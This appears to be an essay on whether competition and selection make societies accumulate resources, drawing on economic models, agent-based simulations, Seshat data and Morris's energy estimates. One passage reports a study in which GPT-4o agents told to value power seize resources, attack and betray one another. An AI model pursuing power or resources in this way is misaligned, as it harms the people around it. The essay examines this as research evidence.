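| 100 | 200 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 1.3 | 75 |
| 400 | 400 | 1.0 | 0 |

Thomas Malthus expected populations to grow until they reached subsistence. In Levine and Modica's model, a society at subsistence has 400 people and nothing to spare, and it loses its land to neighbours who limit their numbers to 100. A society of 25 people lives twice as well as one of 100 but is weaker.

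Nobody in the model wants free resources. Each family wants as many children as possible and has fewer only because its neighbours would shun it for exceeding the local limit. People on different plots could have settled on many other limits, but conflict removes most of those that leave fewer resources for fighting. The population stops at 100 because that size makes the society hardest to displace. Dawkins's trees similarly stop at a height that is neither good for the forest nor an efficient use of wood.

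To prevail, a society must also spend its free resources on fighting. Levine and Modica imagine people who like jewellery but not swords, and who can spend their surplus on either. A custom of shunning anyone who buys jewellery can sustain itself, and the society with swords then defeats the society with jewellery. Levine and Modica call this outcome inefficient but "very functional indeed". They expect a king who spends his surplus on palaces to have worse long-run prospects than one whose customs oblige him to spend it on war.

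Technical progress need not make people richer under these conditions. If productivity doubles, so that output is $40\sqrt z$, free resources peak when 400 people produce 800 units. The society then has four times as many free resources, but output per person is still two units. With other production formulas, output per person can rise or fall.

The spread of farming may be a case where income per person fell. As an invented example, suppose each person needs 1 unit to live, and a plot supports either ten foragers who produce 3 units each or 100 farmers who produce 1.5 each. The foragers have 20 units to spare and the farmers have 50, so the farmers win although each is half as rich. Levine and Modica cite Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi's argument that early farming made individuals worse off and spread because farmers conquered foragers.

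The same accounting applies to conflicting goals. If two societies each have 100 people and an output of 200, but the factions in one insist on 40 units of transfers to their supporters, that society has only 60 free units while its neighbour has 100. Survival in the model depends on how much the factions use up in settling their disagreement, however deep it is. Competition could therefore favour institutions that limit how much a divided society uses up in its disputes, even if the factions never agree on goals.

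### What the result depends on

Several assumptions do much of the work in the theorem:

- *A single measure of strength.* Levine and Modica call this their strongest assumption. If society A could beat B, B could beat C and C could beat A, there might be no strongest society to take over.
- *No safe borders between expansionary rivals.* An expansionary society that is at least as strong as another always has a fair chance of taking its land. This rules out a lasting balance between two expansionary powers from the start.
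- *No added danger from having several enemies.* Divided opponents are never more likely to disrupt a society than a single opponent with the same total strength.
- *Someone who wants to expand.* At least one self-enforcing arrangement has to be expansionary. A world made up only of insular societies would be under no such pressure.
- *Short-sighted people.* They neither save for later wars nor foresee them, so the model leaves out deterrence and long-term bargains by design.
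- *A very long run.* The result describes how the world would divide its time among societies if disruptions were extremely rare. Reaching the strongest society could take longer than all of recorded history.

In the examples, they also assume that a society can turn its surplus into military power effectively.

In *Survival of the Weakest*, Levine and Modica (2022) relax their earlier model of conflict and study two societies competing for two units of land. Each society has a commercial elite and a military elite. *Extractive* institutions favour the military elite, which takes more from the commercial elite, while *inclusive* institutions favour the commercial elite. Extractive societies are more likely to win a direct fight, but a society defending its own land has an advantage.

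The new model also includes *outsiders*, who can interfere with the two societies but are hard for them to attack. England, protected by the sea and its navy, often played this role in continental Europe. Outsiders have reason to oppose a single dominant power because it might threaten them next. They can shelter rebels, supply troops or attack while the dominant power's army is elsewhere, as Wellington did in Spain when Napoleon marched on Moscow.

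The long-run outcome depends on the strength of the outsiders and on military technology:

| Outsiders | Defence | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Either kind | One extractive society dominates |
| Strong | Mostly walls | Extractive societies balance each other |
| Strong | Mostly active forces | Inclusive societies balance each other |

When fortifications are less effective, a society needs stronger forces to defend itself. This reduces the military elite's incentive to establish extractive institutions relative to the commercial elite's incentive to fight for inclusive ones. Societies that would probably lose a single battle can therefore last. Levine and Modica match the three outcomes to China, India and Europe, a match that needs to be checked against the historical evidence. According to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* (2019), J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the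 Weak* that early modern Europeans had no general military superiority.

In the later model, survival is less closely tied to maximum strength, and the strongest society no longer has to absorb all the others. The model also allows more choice, because an elite decides whether to start a conflict and how hard to fight, though the elite still looks only one period ahead.

The result would change again if societies gained people mainly by attracting them. The economist Jeffrey Ely modelled institutions that spread through voluntary migration and found that such migration favours economically efficient ones. In the example, a place with 25 people and 4 units each might draw people from a place with 100 people and 2 units each, though it would become poorer as they arrived. Levine and Modica reply that institutions have historically spread more often by invasion.

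### When competition limits choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a related theory, *military-economic adaptationism*, to explain long-run trends in technology. People can use a new technology in many ways or ignore it. But if one group gains wealth or military strength by adopting it, other groups will eventually have to adopt it too or risk losing their resources to that group. Dafoe described this competitive pressure in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

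He describes several levels of selection. People can experiment freely with a new way of life for a while, but they need resources to sustain and spread it, so it has to survive economic competition. Over longer periods, it must also survive military competition. He places the natural environment above both, since a society that defeats its rivals may still exhaust its soil.

The theory is meant to explain large patterns over long periods. A historian who follows a single invention for ten years will find people with different ideas arguing about what to build, and their choices may well decide its design. Some historians therefore dismiss the larger patterns. Dafoe compares them to scientists who study how wind and stones make waves and dismiss a colleague's discovery that the water level follows the moon. The colleague has found a real pattern, but still needs to explain how the moon moves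 the water. Dafoe proposes that competition explains the patterns in history.

The pressure also depends on whether stronger countries can easily reach a society and want to. The sea protected Japan from this pressure for about two centuries, while its Tokugawa government wanted little to do with the outside world. The government brought gunmaking under central control and, Dafoe says, paid gunmakers not to make guns. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demanded that Japan open to trade, and promised to come back with more ships. After some fifteen years of struggle over how to respond, a new government under the emperor set out to learn Western industry and warfare.

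Dafoe and Schmookler both treat Japan as a society that competition forced to change. Japanese leaders saw what had happened elsewhere in Asia and changed course before a foreign power could conquer Japan and replace its institutions. In Levine and Modica's model, by contrast, a plot of land gets new institutions when another society conquers it.

### Selection or choice

Imagine ten territories of equal size, each with its own institutions. Five put 10% of their output into armies and reserves, and the other five put in 30%. A century later, three put in 10% and seven put in 30%, so the average has risen from 20% to 24%. The same rise could have happened either because the high savers conquered two of the others and imposed their own institutions, or because two governments saw the danger and raised taxes.

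An equation by the geneticist George Price separates the two possibilities. Let $s$ be the share of output that a society sets aside, and $w$ the number of territories that have its institutions at the end. If the total number of territories stays the same,

$$\Delta\bar s=\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)+\overline{w\,\Delta s},$$

where a bar means the average over the original societies. The covariance is positive when societies that set aside more also gain more territory, so it measures selection. The last term measures changes in the institutions themselves. If conquest caused the rise in the example, the covariance is 4 percentage points and the last term is zero. If reform caused it, no territory changed hands, so the covariance is zero and the last term is 4.

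The fact that surviving societies accumulate resources does not show that they pursue accumulation. A surviving society may have saved for centuries because of religious customs that have nothing to do with war. It would keep saving even if a different policy became safer, while a society that saved for security would change its policy.

To be a complete explanation, selection also needs *variation*, so that societies differ in how much they accumulate, and *inheritance*, so that the places that successful societies take over adopt their institutions. Schmookler's observation about industrial countries suggests that inheritance is often weak, because the conquered may keep most of their own ways.

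Selection also needs enough *turnover of societies*, meaning that some must disappear or lose land often enough to outweigh changes that happen for other reasons. Suppose that in each century, high savers take over a fraction $c$ of the territories with low savings, while a fraction $m$ of the high savers lapse into low saving, perhaps because a new faction comes to power. The share of high savers settles at

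$$\frac{c}{c+m}.$$

If $c$ is 20% and $m$ is 5%, this is 80%. If conquest becomes rarer and $c$ falls to 1%, it is only 17%, and a society's internal politics then matters far more than military threats from its neighbours.

Conquest is now rare. Waltz himself remarked that few states die, and conquest has eliminated hardly any recognised state since 1945. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined a great deal, though he thinks warnings about national security still influence domestic politics. Inheritance from more violent centuries could explain why states have tax offices and armies, but not why they keep adding to them. Economic rivalry may continue the competitive pressure in another form.

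States also learn by watching each other. Schmookler, in *The Parable of the Tribes*, illustrates this with moths that became darker over generations because predators ate the pale ones. Moths with human intelligence would have looked for ways to darken themselves instead of waiting for chance. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology because their leaders want to avoid attack or coercion by other states. Levine and Modica mention Japan as an exception to their account of how industrial societies overwhelmed the rest, because Japan chose to industrialise.

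Dafoe calls this kind of learning *vicarious selection*. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building a series of aeroplanes and seeing which ones crash. Similarly, a government can study its neighbours' defeats and reform before it suffers one. The threat of selection still shapes what the government does, but it accumulates resources because it expects them to help. This is much better evidence of purpose than survival alone. Some imitation involves less reasoning, however. Dafoe notes that communities often copy those they admire, and that wealth and power tend to attract admiration.

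When a government does reason this way, it may do so for its rulers rather than for the whole society. Schmookler gives three reasons to doubt that colonised peoples freely chose to modernise after independence: colonial rule had destroyed much of what they might have gone back to, they had learned how dangerous weakness was, and the leaders who made the choice were often the most westernised members of their societies. In 1978 the Shah of Iran warned that a "third-class country will be crushed" and called on the whole nation to make sacrifices. A revolution overthrew him the following year. Schmookler leaves open how much of modernisation was free choice, and adds that a forced change might still leave people better off.

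Competition can also change what rulers want. Schmookler argued that the selection for power produces states and ruling elites for whom extending their domination is "an end in itself". Such an elite may first have gained its position because its ambition was useful in war. It would keep accumulating after the danger had passed, because accumulation, once a means to the society's survival, had become the elite's final goal.

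## Simulated societies

Computer models allow something similar to rerunning history with less ambitious rulers to see whether their states would still have grown. In an *agent-based model*, a programmer creates many simple actors, gives each of them rules for responding to its surroundings, and runs the program to see what collective pattern the rules produce, without choosing that pattern in advance.

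If a pattern appears in a simulation, the rules were enough to produce it. Other rules might produce it too, so even a close match with history doesn't show that real people followed the simulated ones. A model can also provide evidence against an explanation. According to the review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Kondor and Turchin tested whether exhausted soil could explain the population booms and busts of early farming societies, and concluded that it could not.

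To test whether conflicting goals stop a society from accumulating resources, we need a model whose members have conflicting goals. In most of the best-known models, every member has the same goal.

### Sugar and wealth

*Growing Artificial Societies* (Epstein and Axtell, 1996) describes Sugarscape, a landscape with two mountains of sugar. Each actor looks as far as it can, goes to the spot with the most sugar and collects it. Actors differ in how far they can see and how much sugar they burn when they move. They keep what they don't burn, and die if they run out.

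A few actors soon own most of the sugar. They tend to be those that see far, burn little and live long. Wealth is much more unequal than income, because small differences in income add up. Suppose two actors each collect four units per move, but one burns three and the other burns one. After 100 moves, the first has saved 100 units and the second 300. MIT Technology Review reports that wealth remained unequal across repeated runs with many variations of the rules and the landscape.

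Sugarscape shows that members of a society can accumulate resources without reasoning about what the resources are for. An actor with a thousand units still heads for the richest spot it can see, because its rule doesn't depend on how much it already owns. When Epstein and Axtell let actors following this rule reproduce, the society sometimes ruined itself by growing until it destroyed its environment.

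In a longer version of Sugarscape, two culturally distinct tribes form around the mountains, expand into the lowlands and fight. Members of both tribes want sugar, so they compete for the same resource but do not disagree about what to use it for. The model therefore does not test whether conflicting final goals prevent a society from accumulating resources like an agent.

### When a group becomes a new actor

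The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to know how independent political units could combine into a larger one. Axelrod (1995), in *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, set three criteria for recognising a new actor, based largely on how countries recognise new states:

- *Control:* its subordinates rarely rebel and have no foreign policy of their own.
- *Collective action:* the strong protect the weak, and members act together towards outsiders.
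- *Recognition:* outsiders treat it as an actor.

His model has ten actors in a circle, each starting with between 300 and 500 units of wealth. Every year, three randomly chosen actors get a chance to demand tribute. The target can either fight or hand over 250 units, or everything it has if it owns less. In a fight, each side normally loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other side's wealth. At the end of the year, every actor harvests 20 units.

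The target chooses whichever option loses it less. If it has at least 250 units, it will pay a lone demander with wealth $W$ only if

$$0.25W>250,$$

so the demander needs more than 1,000 units. Nobody starts with more than 500, which is why early demands usually lead to fights.

Allies make it easier to collect tribute. Two actors become 10 percentage points more committed to each other when one pays the other or they fight on the same side, and 10 points less committed when they fight on opposite sides. In later fights, neighbours join the side to which they are more committed and contribute a percentage of their wealth equal to that commitment. In one run, actor 5 fought its neighbour, actor 4, in year 9. The next year, actor 4 was so weak that it paid actor 5 tribute. With actor 4's support, actor 5 collected tribute from actor 3 in year 11, and by year 14 actors 3 and 4 were both helping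 it fight actor 2.

Actors that are all at least 50% committed to each other form a cluster. Axelrod found that clusters met his criteria to a high degree. No member ever fought the strongest member of its own cluster, members acted together against outsiders, and outsiders took this into account. The last result is partly built into the model, because every actor can see everyone else's wealth and commitments.

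Clusters form under many conditions, but their histories vary widely. Five runs with the same settings produced different numbers of wealthy actors and different patterns of war, and even runs of 10,000 years never reached a stable pattern. In one run, the strongest actor's commitments brought it into its allies' wars, which destroyed more than three-quarters of all wealth around year 900. When Axelrod let every actor reach every other, as navies would allow, a single power tended to dominate.

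Wealth grows only through the harvest. Tribute moves it between actors, war destroys it, and forming a cluster adds none. Without tribute or war, each actor would have had about 20,400 units after a thousand years. In Axelrod's five runs, 36 of the 50 actors ended with 10,000 or less, which is under half that amount. A cluster could make its members richer by preventing fights between them, but its strongest member takes much of the benefit.

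The criteria also don't require a cluster to form its own goals, which List and Pettit require of a group agent. A cluster mostly serves its strongest member, much as a territory serves Olson's stationary bandit. All ten actors seek wealth by the same rule, so the model does not test what happens when members want wealth for incompatible purposes.

### States with changing borders

The actors in Axelrod's model could impoverish each other but never take each other's land. Cederman (2002) argued in *Endogenizing geopolitical boundaries with agent-based modeling* that models of long periods should let the actors themselves change, because states merge, break up and reorganise.

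*Modeling the size of wars* (Cederman, 2003) simulates many small states on a grid. Each state taxes its provinces, divides its forces among its borders and is more likely to attack where a neighbour is weak. The winner takes over the province it attacked, so a few large states gradually replace many small ones. The severity of the simulated wars followed a *power law*, as it does in real wars between states. Roughly, if wars that kill at least 100,000 people are three times as common as wars that kill at least a million, then wars that kill at least a million are three times as common as wars that kill at least ten million. The result is not fully robust, because it depends on assuming that technology improves over time and that states decide whether to fight according to local circumstances and chance.

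Cederman and Girardin (2005), in *Growing Sovereignty*, turned to the organisation inside each state. They modelled early modern Europe's shift from indirect rule, in which a king governs through local lords, to direct rule through his own officials. A ruler has to weigh the number of intermediaries against the distance to the province. Suppose a province yields 100 units in tax and passes them through two lords who each keep 30%. The king receives 49. If better roads let his own officials bring him 60, he gains by removing the lords, and the state's revenue grows although the province produces no more. (These figures are invented.)

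The lords in this example have their own use for the money, and the king's revenue grows because he no longer needs their cooperation. A state could overcome conflicting goals in this way without reconciling them. But the states in Cederman's model of war all seek territory and revenue by the same rules, so the model doesn't test whether disagreement about goals would slow their growth.

### Chiefdoms that rise and fall

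Gavrilets, Anderson and Turchin, in *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, asked how independent villages combined into chiefdoms and states, and why these so often fell apart. Each village in their model produces resources and can have several subordinate villages, which give it a fixed share of everything they produce or receive. A *polity* is a chief village with all its subordinates, and its power is the total amount of resources that reaches the chief village.

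Each year, a chief decides whether to attack its weakest neighbour, and each village directly below a chief decides whether to rebel. If two polities have powers $F_1$ and $F_2$, the first wins an attack on the second with probability

$$\frac{F_1^{\alpha}}{F_1^{\alpha}+F_2^{\alpha}}.$$

A higher $\alpha$ means that strength matters more and luck less. If one side is twice as strong, its odds of winning are 2 to 1 when $\alpha$ is 1, and 4 to 1 when $\alpha$ is 2. When a chief dies, a random number of subordinate villages become independent without a fight.

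A calculation shows why large polities are fragile. Suppose every village produces one unit and pays a fifth of its total to the chief above it. A chief with six subordinates has 2.2 units. If each subordinate acquires six villages, the polity grows from seven villages to 43, but the chief's total only rises to 3.64. If one subordinate rebels with its six villages, it has 2.2 units against the chief's 3.2. The formula gives it a 41% chance of holding out when $\alpha$ is 1, and a 32% chance when $\alpha$ is 2.

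Gavrilets and colleagues ran the model for 1,000 years with each of 486 combinations of settings. Polities of various sizes formed within 50 to 100 years. After that, the average size and complexity stayed about the same, while individual polities kept growing and collapsing. On average, even the ten most significant complex chiefdoms lasted less than 70 years, which is comparable with archaeological estimates. Two settings explained most of the variation between runs:

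| Setting | Share of variation in the largest polity's size | Share of variation in how long complex chiefdoms lasted |
|---|---|---|
| How much strength matters in fights ($\alpha$) | 39.8% | 19.9% |
| How long chiefs stay in power | 33.8% | 55.5% |
| Number of villages on the map | 13.2% | 3.4% |
| Share paid as tribute | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Differences in villages' productivity | 0.8% | 0.7% |

Unlike Olson's stationary bandit, these chiefs never plan far ahead. Long reigns still help them because villages break away less often when chiefs die less often. A stable dynasty could therefore make a state last longer even if its rulers were no more patient than anyone else.

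The model describes how resources become concentrated, but not how a society accumulates them. Each village has a fixed maximum output, and when war reduces its output, it recovers slowly. A chief can become richer only by drawing tribute from more villages. All chiefs want more tribute, and villages rebel when they expect to succeed. The model therefore contains conflicts over power but no disagreement about what the tribute is for, so it doesn't test the effect of conflicting final goals.

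### Large states on a real map

Turchin and Gavrilets later built a model with Thomas Currie and Edward Turner that they could compare with the historical map. In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), they divided Africa and Eurasia into squares about 100 kilometres wide. Their main inputs were where people farmed, where the mountains were, and where horse warfare began to spread, which they placed along the edge of the Eurasian steppe.

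Every farming square starts as an independent society. Squares occasionally acquire burdensome institutions that help large societies hold together, but they lose them more easily than they gain them. Societies with more of these institutions are better at winning wars and less likely to break up. A conquered square may adopt the winner's institutions, and better military technology makes adoption more likely.

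They then compared the model's large states with those that existed between 1500 BC and 1500 AD. The model explained 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared. Without the spread of military technology it explained only 16%, while removing the protection that mountains give to defenders reduced the fit by less. These results are good evidence that the spread of military technology helps to explain the pattern. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the mechanism, because the researchers used history to decide where the technology started, and another process that began near the steppe might fit equally well.

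*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) presents a later model of the same continents and period, with farming states and confederations of steppe nomads. To match the historical record, Bennett had to include several regional advances in military and agricultural technology. A model may therefore need particular events as well as general rules about states, and a modeller can identify those events only by looking at the history.

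Nobody in the 2013 model has goals. Conquest in it spreads the institutions that make societies strong, as in Levine and Modica's analytical model. The 2013 model supports the idea that selection can produce large states, but it can't show whether disagreement about goals would have prevented those states from forming, or whether they behaved like agents.

### Language models with different values

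Researchers can now simulate societies with language models and tell the models in words what to value. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) simulates a town of 25 residents, each run by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Residents work in three factories and exchange messages. They can also give each other resources, raise new residents or attack. Each resident needs about one unit of resources a day to survive and starts with roughly a week's supply.

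The town has almost nothing to accumulate. Its factories can produce at most 25 units a day, which is about what 25 residents need. A resident with $x$ units who attacks one with $y$ units succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-y)}},$$

which is 50% if they are equally rich and 88% if the attacker has two units more. A successful attacker kills the target and takes everything it owned, and a failed attack has no effect. A resident who cared only about gathering resources would have reason to attack almost every day.

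Zhang and colleagues instructed the residents to embrace or reject one of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, such as benevolence, tradition and power. In the main experiments, all residents received the same instruction. The population quickly collapsed when they rejected benevolence and stayed low when they valued power. Rejecting tradition produced a brief boom, apparently because residents accepted newcomers more readily. Valuing power also raised output per resident, but this may partly reflect the smaller population, because with these settings, when one worker in a factory dies, the others each receive more.

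To measure *power-seeking*, the researchers had another model, GPT-5, read the residents' actions, messages and private thoughts in three-day extracts. An action counted as power-seeking if its main aim was to gain control, influence or surplus resources "beyond what is required for short-term survival". Attacking to avoid starvation counted as self-preservation. The researchers checked 30 extracts by hand and found no errors. Power-seeking and betrayal rose most among residents who had been told to value power.

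This is poor evidence for instrumental convergence. The instruction told those residents to value "power and control over resources, people, and outcomes", so they were pursuing power as an end in itself. The definition also doesn't distinguish a resident who wants wealth for its own sake from one who is saving for a purpose. Every resident's instructions also mentioned that more cash makes attacks more likely to succeed, so residents didn't have to discover that resources are useful.

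The behaviour of residents with other values is more informative. Those who valued benevolence cooperated more and showed less hostility, although the rules let them attack without risk. Perhaps they cared about their neighbours' welfare for its own sake, and so had a reason not to rob them. They may also have been acting out the instruction without working out which actions would best serve it.

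In a smaller set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues started with 15 residents and gave an instruction to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of them. The population dropped sharply when about a quarter rejected benevolence, while for valuing power the sharpest change came nearer three-quarters. The exact thresholds are uncertain because each level had only three runs, but a second language model produced a similar overall pattern. These mixed towns come closest to a society with conflicting goals, but the residents without the instruction followed the model's usual tendencies rather than a rival goal.

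The experiments show that changing the values of a group of language models can change whether the group survives, at least when resources are very scarce. People with the same values might behave differently, because language models learn from human writing, and a model told to love power may imitate how people write about the powerful. Zhang and colleagues also warn against applying the results to societies with plentiful resources or strong institutions.

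Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that most simulations of this kind do not yet contain a society. They think a true society needs many members who interact over a long time, have their own objectives, are free to make decisions, and share rules. A team of programs that plan, write and check code does not qualify, because its members have different roles but only one purpose. Lee and colleagues find that members of existing social simulations have individual objectives only to a limited degree.

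This standard is still too weak for a test of conflicting goals. Lee and colleagues require that members be able to pursue their objectives independently, but the objectives can be identical, as when every trader in a market wants profit. The pollution simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues gave citizens different preferences, but its countries had no resources to save. A direct test would need residents with different preferences and factories that produce more than the residents need, so that there was a surplus to save. Half the residents could want to spend the surplus on observatories and the other half on opera houses, and the researchers could compare their reserves with those of a town where everyone wanted the same one. They could then make the goals opposed, and vary whether the residents voted on the surplus, divided it or fought over it.

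## The historical record of accumulation

Researchers have not yet tested in simulations how conflicting goals affect accumulation, but there have been thousands of societies whose members had such goals. Before we ask why those societies gathered resources, we need to know whether they did so steadily.

### Energy since the Ice Age

Energy is a useful thing to measure because people can turn it into almost anything, including food, bricks, armour and opera houses. The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris has estimated how much of it people captured over the last 16,000 years. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, counts food, animal feed, fuel and the raw materials in buildings and goods. The figures are for the "core" of the West, meaning its most developed part at each date:

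| Date | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 |
| 5000 BCE | 8,000 |
| 1300 BCE | 21,500 |
| 1000 BCE | 20,000 |
| 100 CE | 31,000 |
| 700–900 CE | 25,000 |
| 1500 | 27,000 |
| 1700 | 32,000 |
| 1800 | 38,000 |
| 1900 | 92,000 |
| 2000 | 230,000 |

The long-run rise was enormous but not steady. Energy per person in the West fell by about a fifth after the height of the Roman Empire and did not regain its Roman level until about 1700.

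The gap is shorter if we follow whichever region was ahead. Morris does this in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022) and finds that Song dynasty China reached the Roman level around 1100. In the 2010 figures, however, Song China peaked slightly below Rome, so the date of the recovery depends on a difference smaller than the likely error.

The record in the table covers several societies. The Western core lay mostly in the region spanning Iraq, Egypt and Greece until about 1400, then moved through Italy, Spain and France to north-west Europe. By 1900 it lay on both sides of the Atlantic, and by 2000 it was in North America. A family that never left Egypt would have lived in or near the core for most of its history, but outside it during the fastest growth.

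The older figures are also uncertain. Estimates based on Roman output imply that people captured between about 4,400 and 12,700 kilocalories a day, while estimates based on wages in Rome and Pompeii give about 25,000. Morris chose a higher figure because estimates of output leave out much of the firewood, building material, wind and water power that Romans used. He thinks the errors in his wider index of development, which includes energy, are probably below 10% and certainly below 20%, because larger errors would lead to absurd results, such as Rome nearly matching Japan in 1900. This check relies on what historians already believe, so it is weaker than an independent measurement. If the Roman figure were a fifth too high, the decline after Rome would disappear, but no plausible correction would remove the rise since 1800.

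The economic historian Gregory Clark has written that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BCE. Morris partly agrees, since skeletons suggest that food and health were typically no better in 1500 than in 4000 BCE. But excavated houses show that people had far more goods, about three times as many by his estimate. People can therefore accumulate resources for thousands of years without eating better or becoming healthier.

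### Growth per person, per society and for the world

Before industrialisation, the populations of the largest states grew much more than average incomes did. Morris estimates that average incomes rose by less than 50% between 1000 BCE and 175 CE, then fell somewhat by 1350 CE. Between 1000 BCE and 1350 CE, the population of the largest states grew thirtyfold. A ruler at the end of this period could command far more labour and grain than one at the beginning, mostly because he had more subjects.

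For the last two centuries, we can compare Morris's figures with the energy scientist Vaclav Smil's estimates for the whole world, which include wood and other traditional fuels. The two series define energy use differently, so only their growth is comparable:

| | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use (exajoules a year) | 20 | 44 | 400 | 20 times |
| World population (billions) | 1.0 | 1.65 | 6.1 | 6 times |
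| World energy use per person (gigajoules a year) | 20 | 27 | 66 | 3 times |
| Western core, per person (kilocalories a day) | 38,000 | 92,000 | 230,000 | 6 times |

Most people lived outside the core and gained much less than the people in it. In the nineteenth century, energy use per person rose by about a third worldwide but more than doubled in the core.

### Do societies become more complex?

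Measuring energy leaves out organised power, which is also a resource. Seshat, a large historical database, covers it better. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) uses Seshat data on 414 societies from 30 regions, sampled once a century from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900. Research assistants and historians coded the data, and the researchers combined 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, the size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of text and money.

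All nine measures tended to be high or low together. A single index that weights them roughly equally captured 77% of the variation between societies. The researchers also left out one part of the world at a time and predicted the measures for its societies from the pattern elsewhere. The predictions were good for North America and poor for Southeast Asia, which had only eight cases.

These correlations alone do not show growth, because the nine characteristics could also shrink together. The index rose over time in most places, but often in jumps between long periods of little change, and declines were frequent. Some gains outlasted the states that made them. Italy kept writing and coins after the fall of Rome, and Turchin and colleagues suggest that what survives in this way helps later states to grow back. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases in complexity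 were more common than decreases, as we would expect if some persistent force favoured them.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) later tried to identify that force in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, using data on 373 societies from 35 regions. They tested 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, to see which predicted a society's size, hierarchy and government a century later. The spread of iron and cavalry was the best predictor. Other military technology, productive farming and a long history of farming also improved the predictions. Public works, trade, class divisions and religion added little or nothing.

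Their equation for size is

$$S_{t+1}=-0.24+1.2S_t-0.04S_t^2+0.10A_t+0.00002L_t+0.16M_t,$$

plus a random term. $S$ combines population, territory and the largest city on a scale where one more unit means ten times as much. $A$ is the harvest in tonnes per hectare, $L$ is the number of years since farming began, and $M$ is 0 without iron or cavalry and 2 with both.

The equation implies that societies reach a certain size and then barely grow until something else changes. In a region that harvests two tonnes per hectare and has farmed for 5,000 years, that size is about 5.3 without iron and cavalry and about 6.5 with them, which is more than ten times as large. Turchin and colleagues found the same pattern in the territory of the largest empires, which fluctuated around three million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder came into use.

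These results fit Levine and Modica's theory that competition spreads strong institutions, but they don't show whether people chose the change. Cavalry could have enlarged states because rulers understood its uses or because horsemen conquered everyone else, and data with one observation per century can't show which happened. According to *Rise of the war machines*, a society's military technology depended on world population and on connections between regions, and hardly at all on the features of individual states. This suggests that states mostly got their weapons by copying their neighbours.

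Slingerland and colleagues (2020), in *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, raised serious concerns about how the Seshat team turned historical evidence into numbers. The team had already argued, in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* (2018), that its critics misunderstood or misrepresented its methods. But *Nature* retracted Whitehouse et al. (2019), which was about belief in moralising gods. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, most of the relevant entries were missing, the researchers had counted them as evidence that the belief was absent, and excluding them reversed the result.

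The study of the nine characteristics handled gaps better. About 3,700 of its 21,000 entries were missing, and the researchers filled them repeatedly with different plausible values to see how much the results changed. This reduces the risk of a similar mistake but does not replace the missing evidence. The finding that the characteristics move together is probably more secure than the ranking of causes, which also depends on using weapons and armour to measure how much war there was.

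### Collapse

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter offered a reason why growth might reverse. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules, all of which take resources to maintain. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and less. Eventually a society uses so much to maintain its organisation that it has little left to cope with a bad harvest or an invasion, and many of its members would be better off without that organisation.

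Tainter's main example is Rome. Early conquests paid for themselves because the Romans seized treasure that others had accumulated over centuries. Once the treasure was gone, the empire had to pay for garrisons and administrators out of each year's harvest. Emperors put less silver in the coins and raised taxes, and some peasants preferred barbarian rule. Tainter argues that the Romans kept expanding their organisation even after this no longer increased their resources.

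Tainter also argued that a society with strong neighbours cannot simply become less complex, because a neighbour would absorb it. The statistics may therefore show no drop in complexity when a region is conquered.

In 2023 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues tested whether states become more fragile with age. They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate the risk of death at each age, to hundreds of premodern states. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. Tainter's rising burden of complexity could explain this, but so could exhausted soil, growing inequality or rulers who take too much, and the analysis does not distinguish between these explanations. A society's resources can also outlast its state. When the Qing dynasty replaced the Ming in 1644, a devastating war killed many people, but the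 fields, canals and tax registers did not vanish with the old dynasty.

### Why the record looks steadier than it was

A history that covers only the societies that lasted will exaggerate how steadily societies grow. As an invented example, suppose that in each century three-quarters of societies grow their resources by 20% and the rest collapse and lose half of theirs. After four centuries, 32% of societies have never collapsed, and each of those has slightly more than doubled its resources. Someone who studied only those societies would see steady growth of 20% a century, but the average across all societies grew by only 2.5% a century, or about 10% in total.

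Morris's series has a milder version of this problem because the core moves to wherever development is highest, so when one region declines, another can take its place. The Seshat regions are fixed, but Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that a collapse can be "hidden" if a large neighbour takes over the region immediately.

Their sampling also over-represents long-lived states. They included a state only if it existed at the turn of a century, so one that lasted 30 years had about a 30% chance of being included. If half of all states lasted 30 years and the other half 200, the short-lived ones would make up only 23% of the sample.

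The long-run rise in world energy use is still real, because the total includes the societies that lost out. But this weakens the claim that a typical society pursued growth and achieved it, since many societies may have wanted more resources as much as the survivors did and failed to get them.

### Four cases of restraint

If societies seek resources because they are useful, cases where they seem to have turned some down deserve a closer look.

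Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent seven fleets into the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He, and then stopped. The Yongle emperor and his palace eunuchs had favoured the voyages, while many civil officials objected to the expense. After the emperor died in 1424, his successor suspended the voyages, and the next emperor sent only one more fleet. Rulers therefore made the decision to stop, with the support of one court faction. They could also spend the money on defending the northern frontier against the Mongols, so outside pressure contributed to the restraint. About four centuries passed before pressure from European navies made China build a modern fleet.

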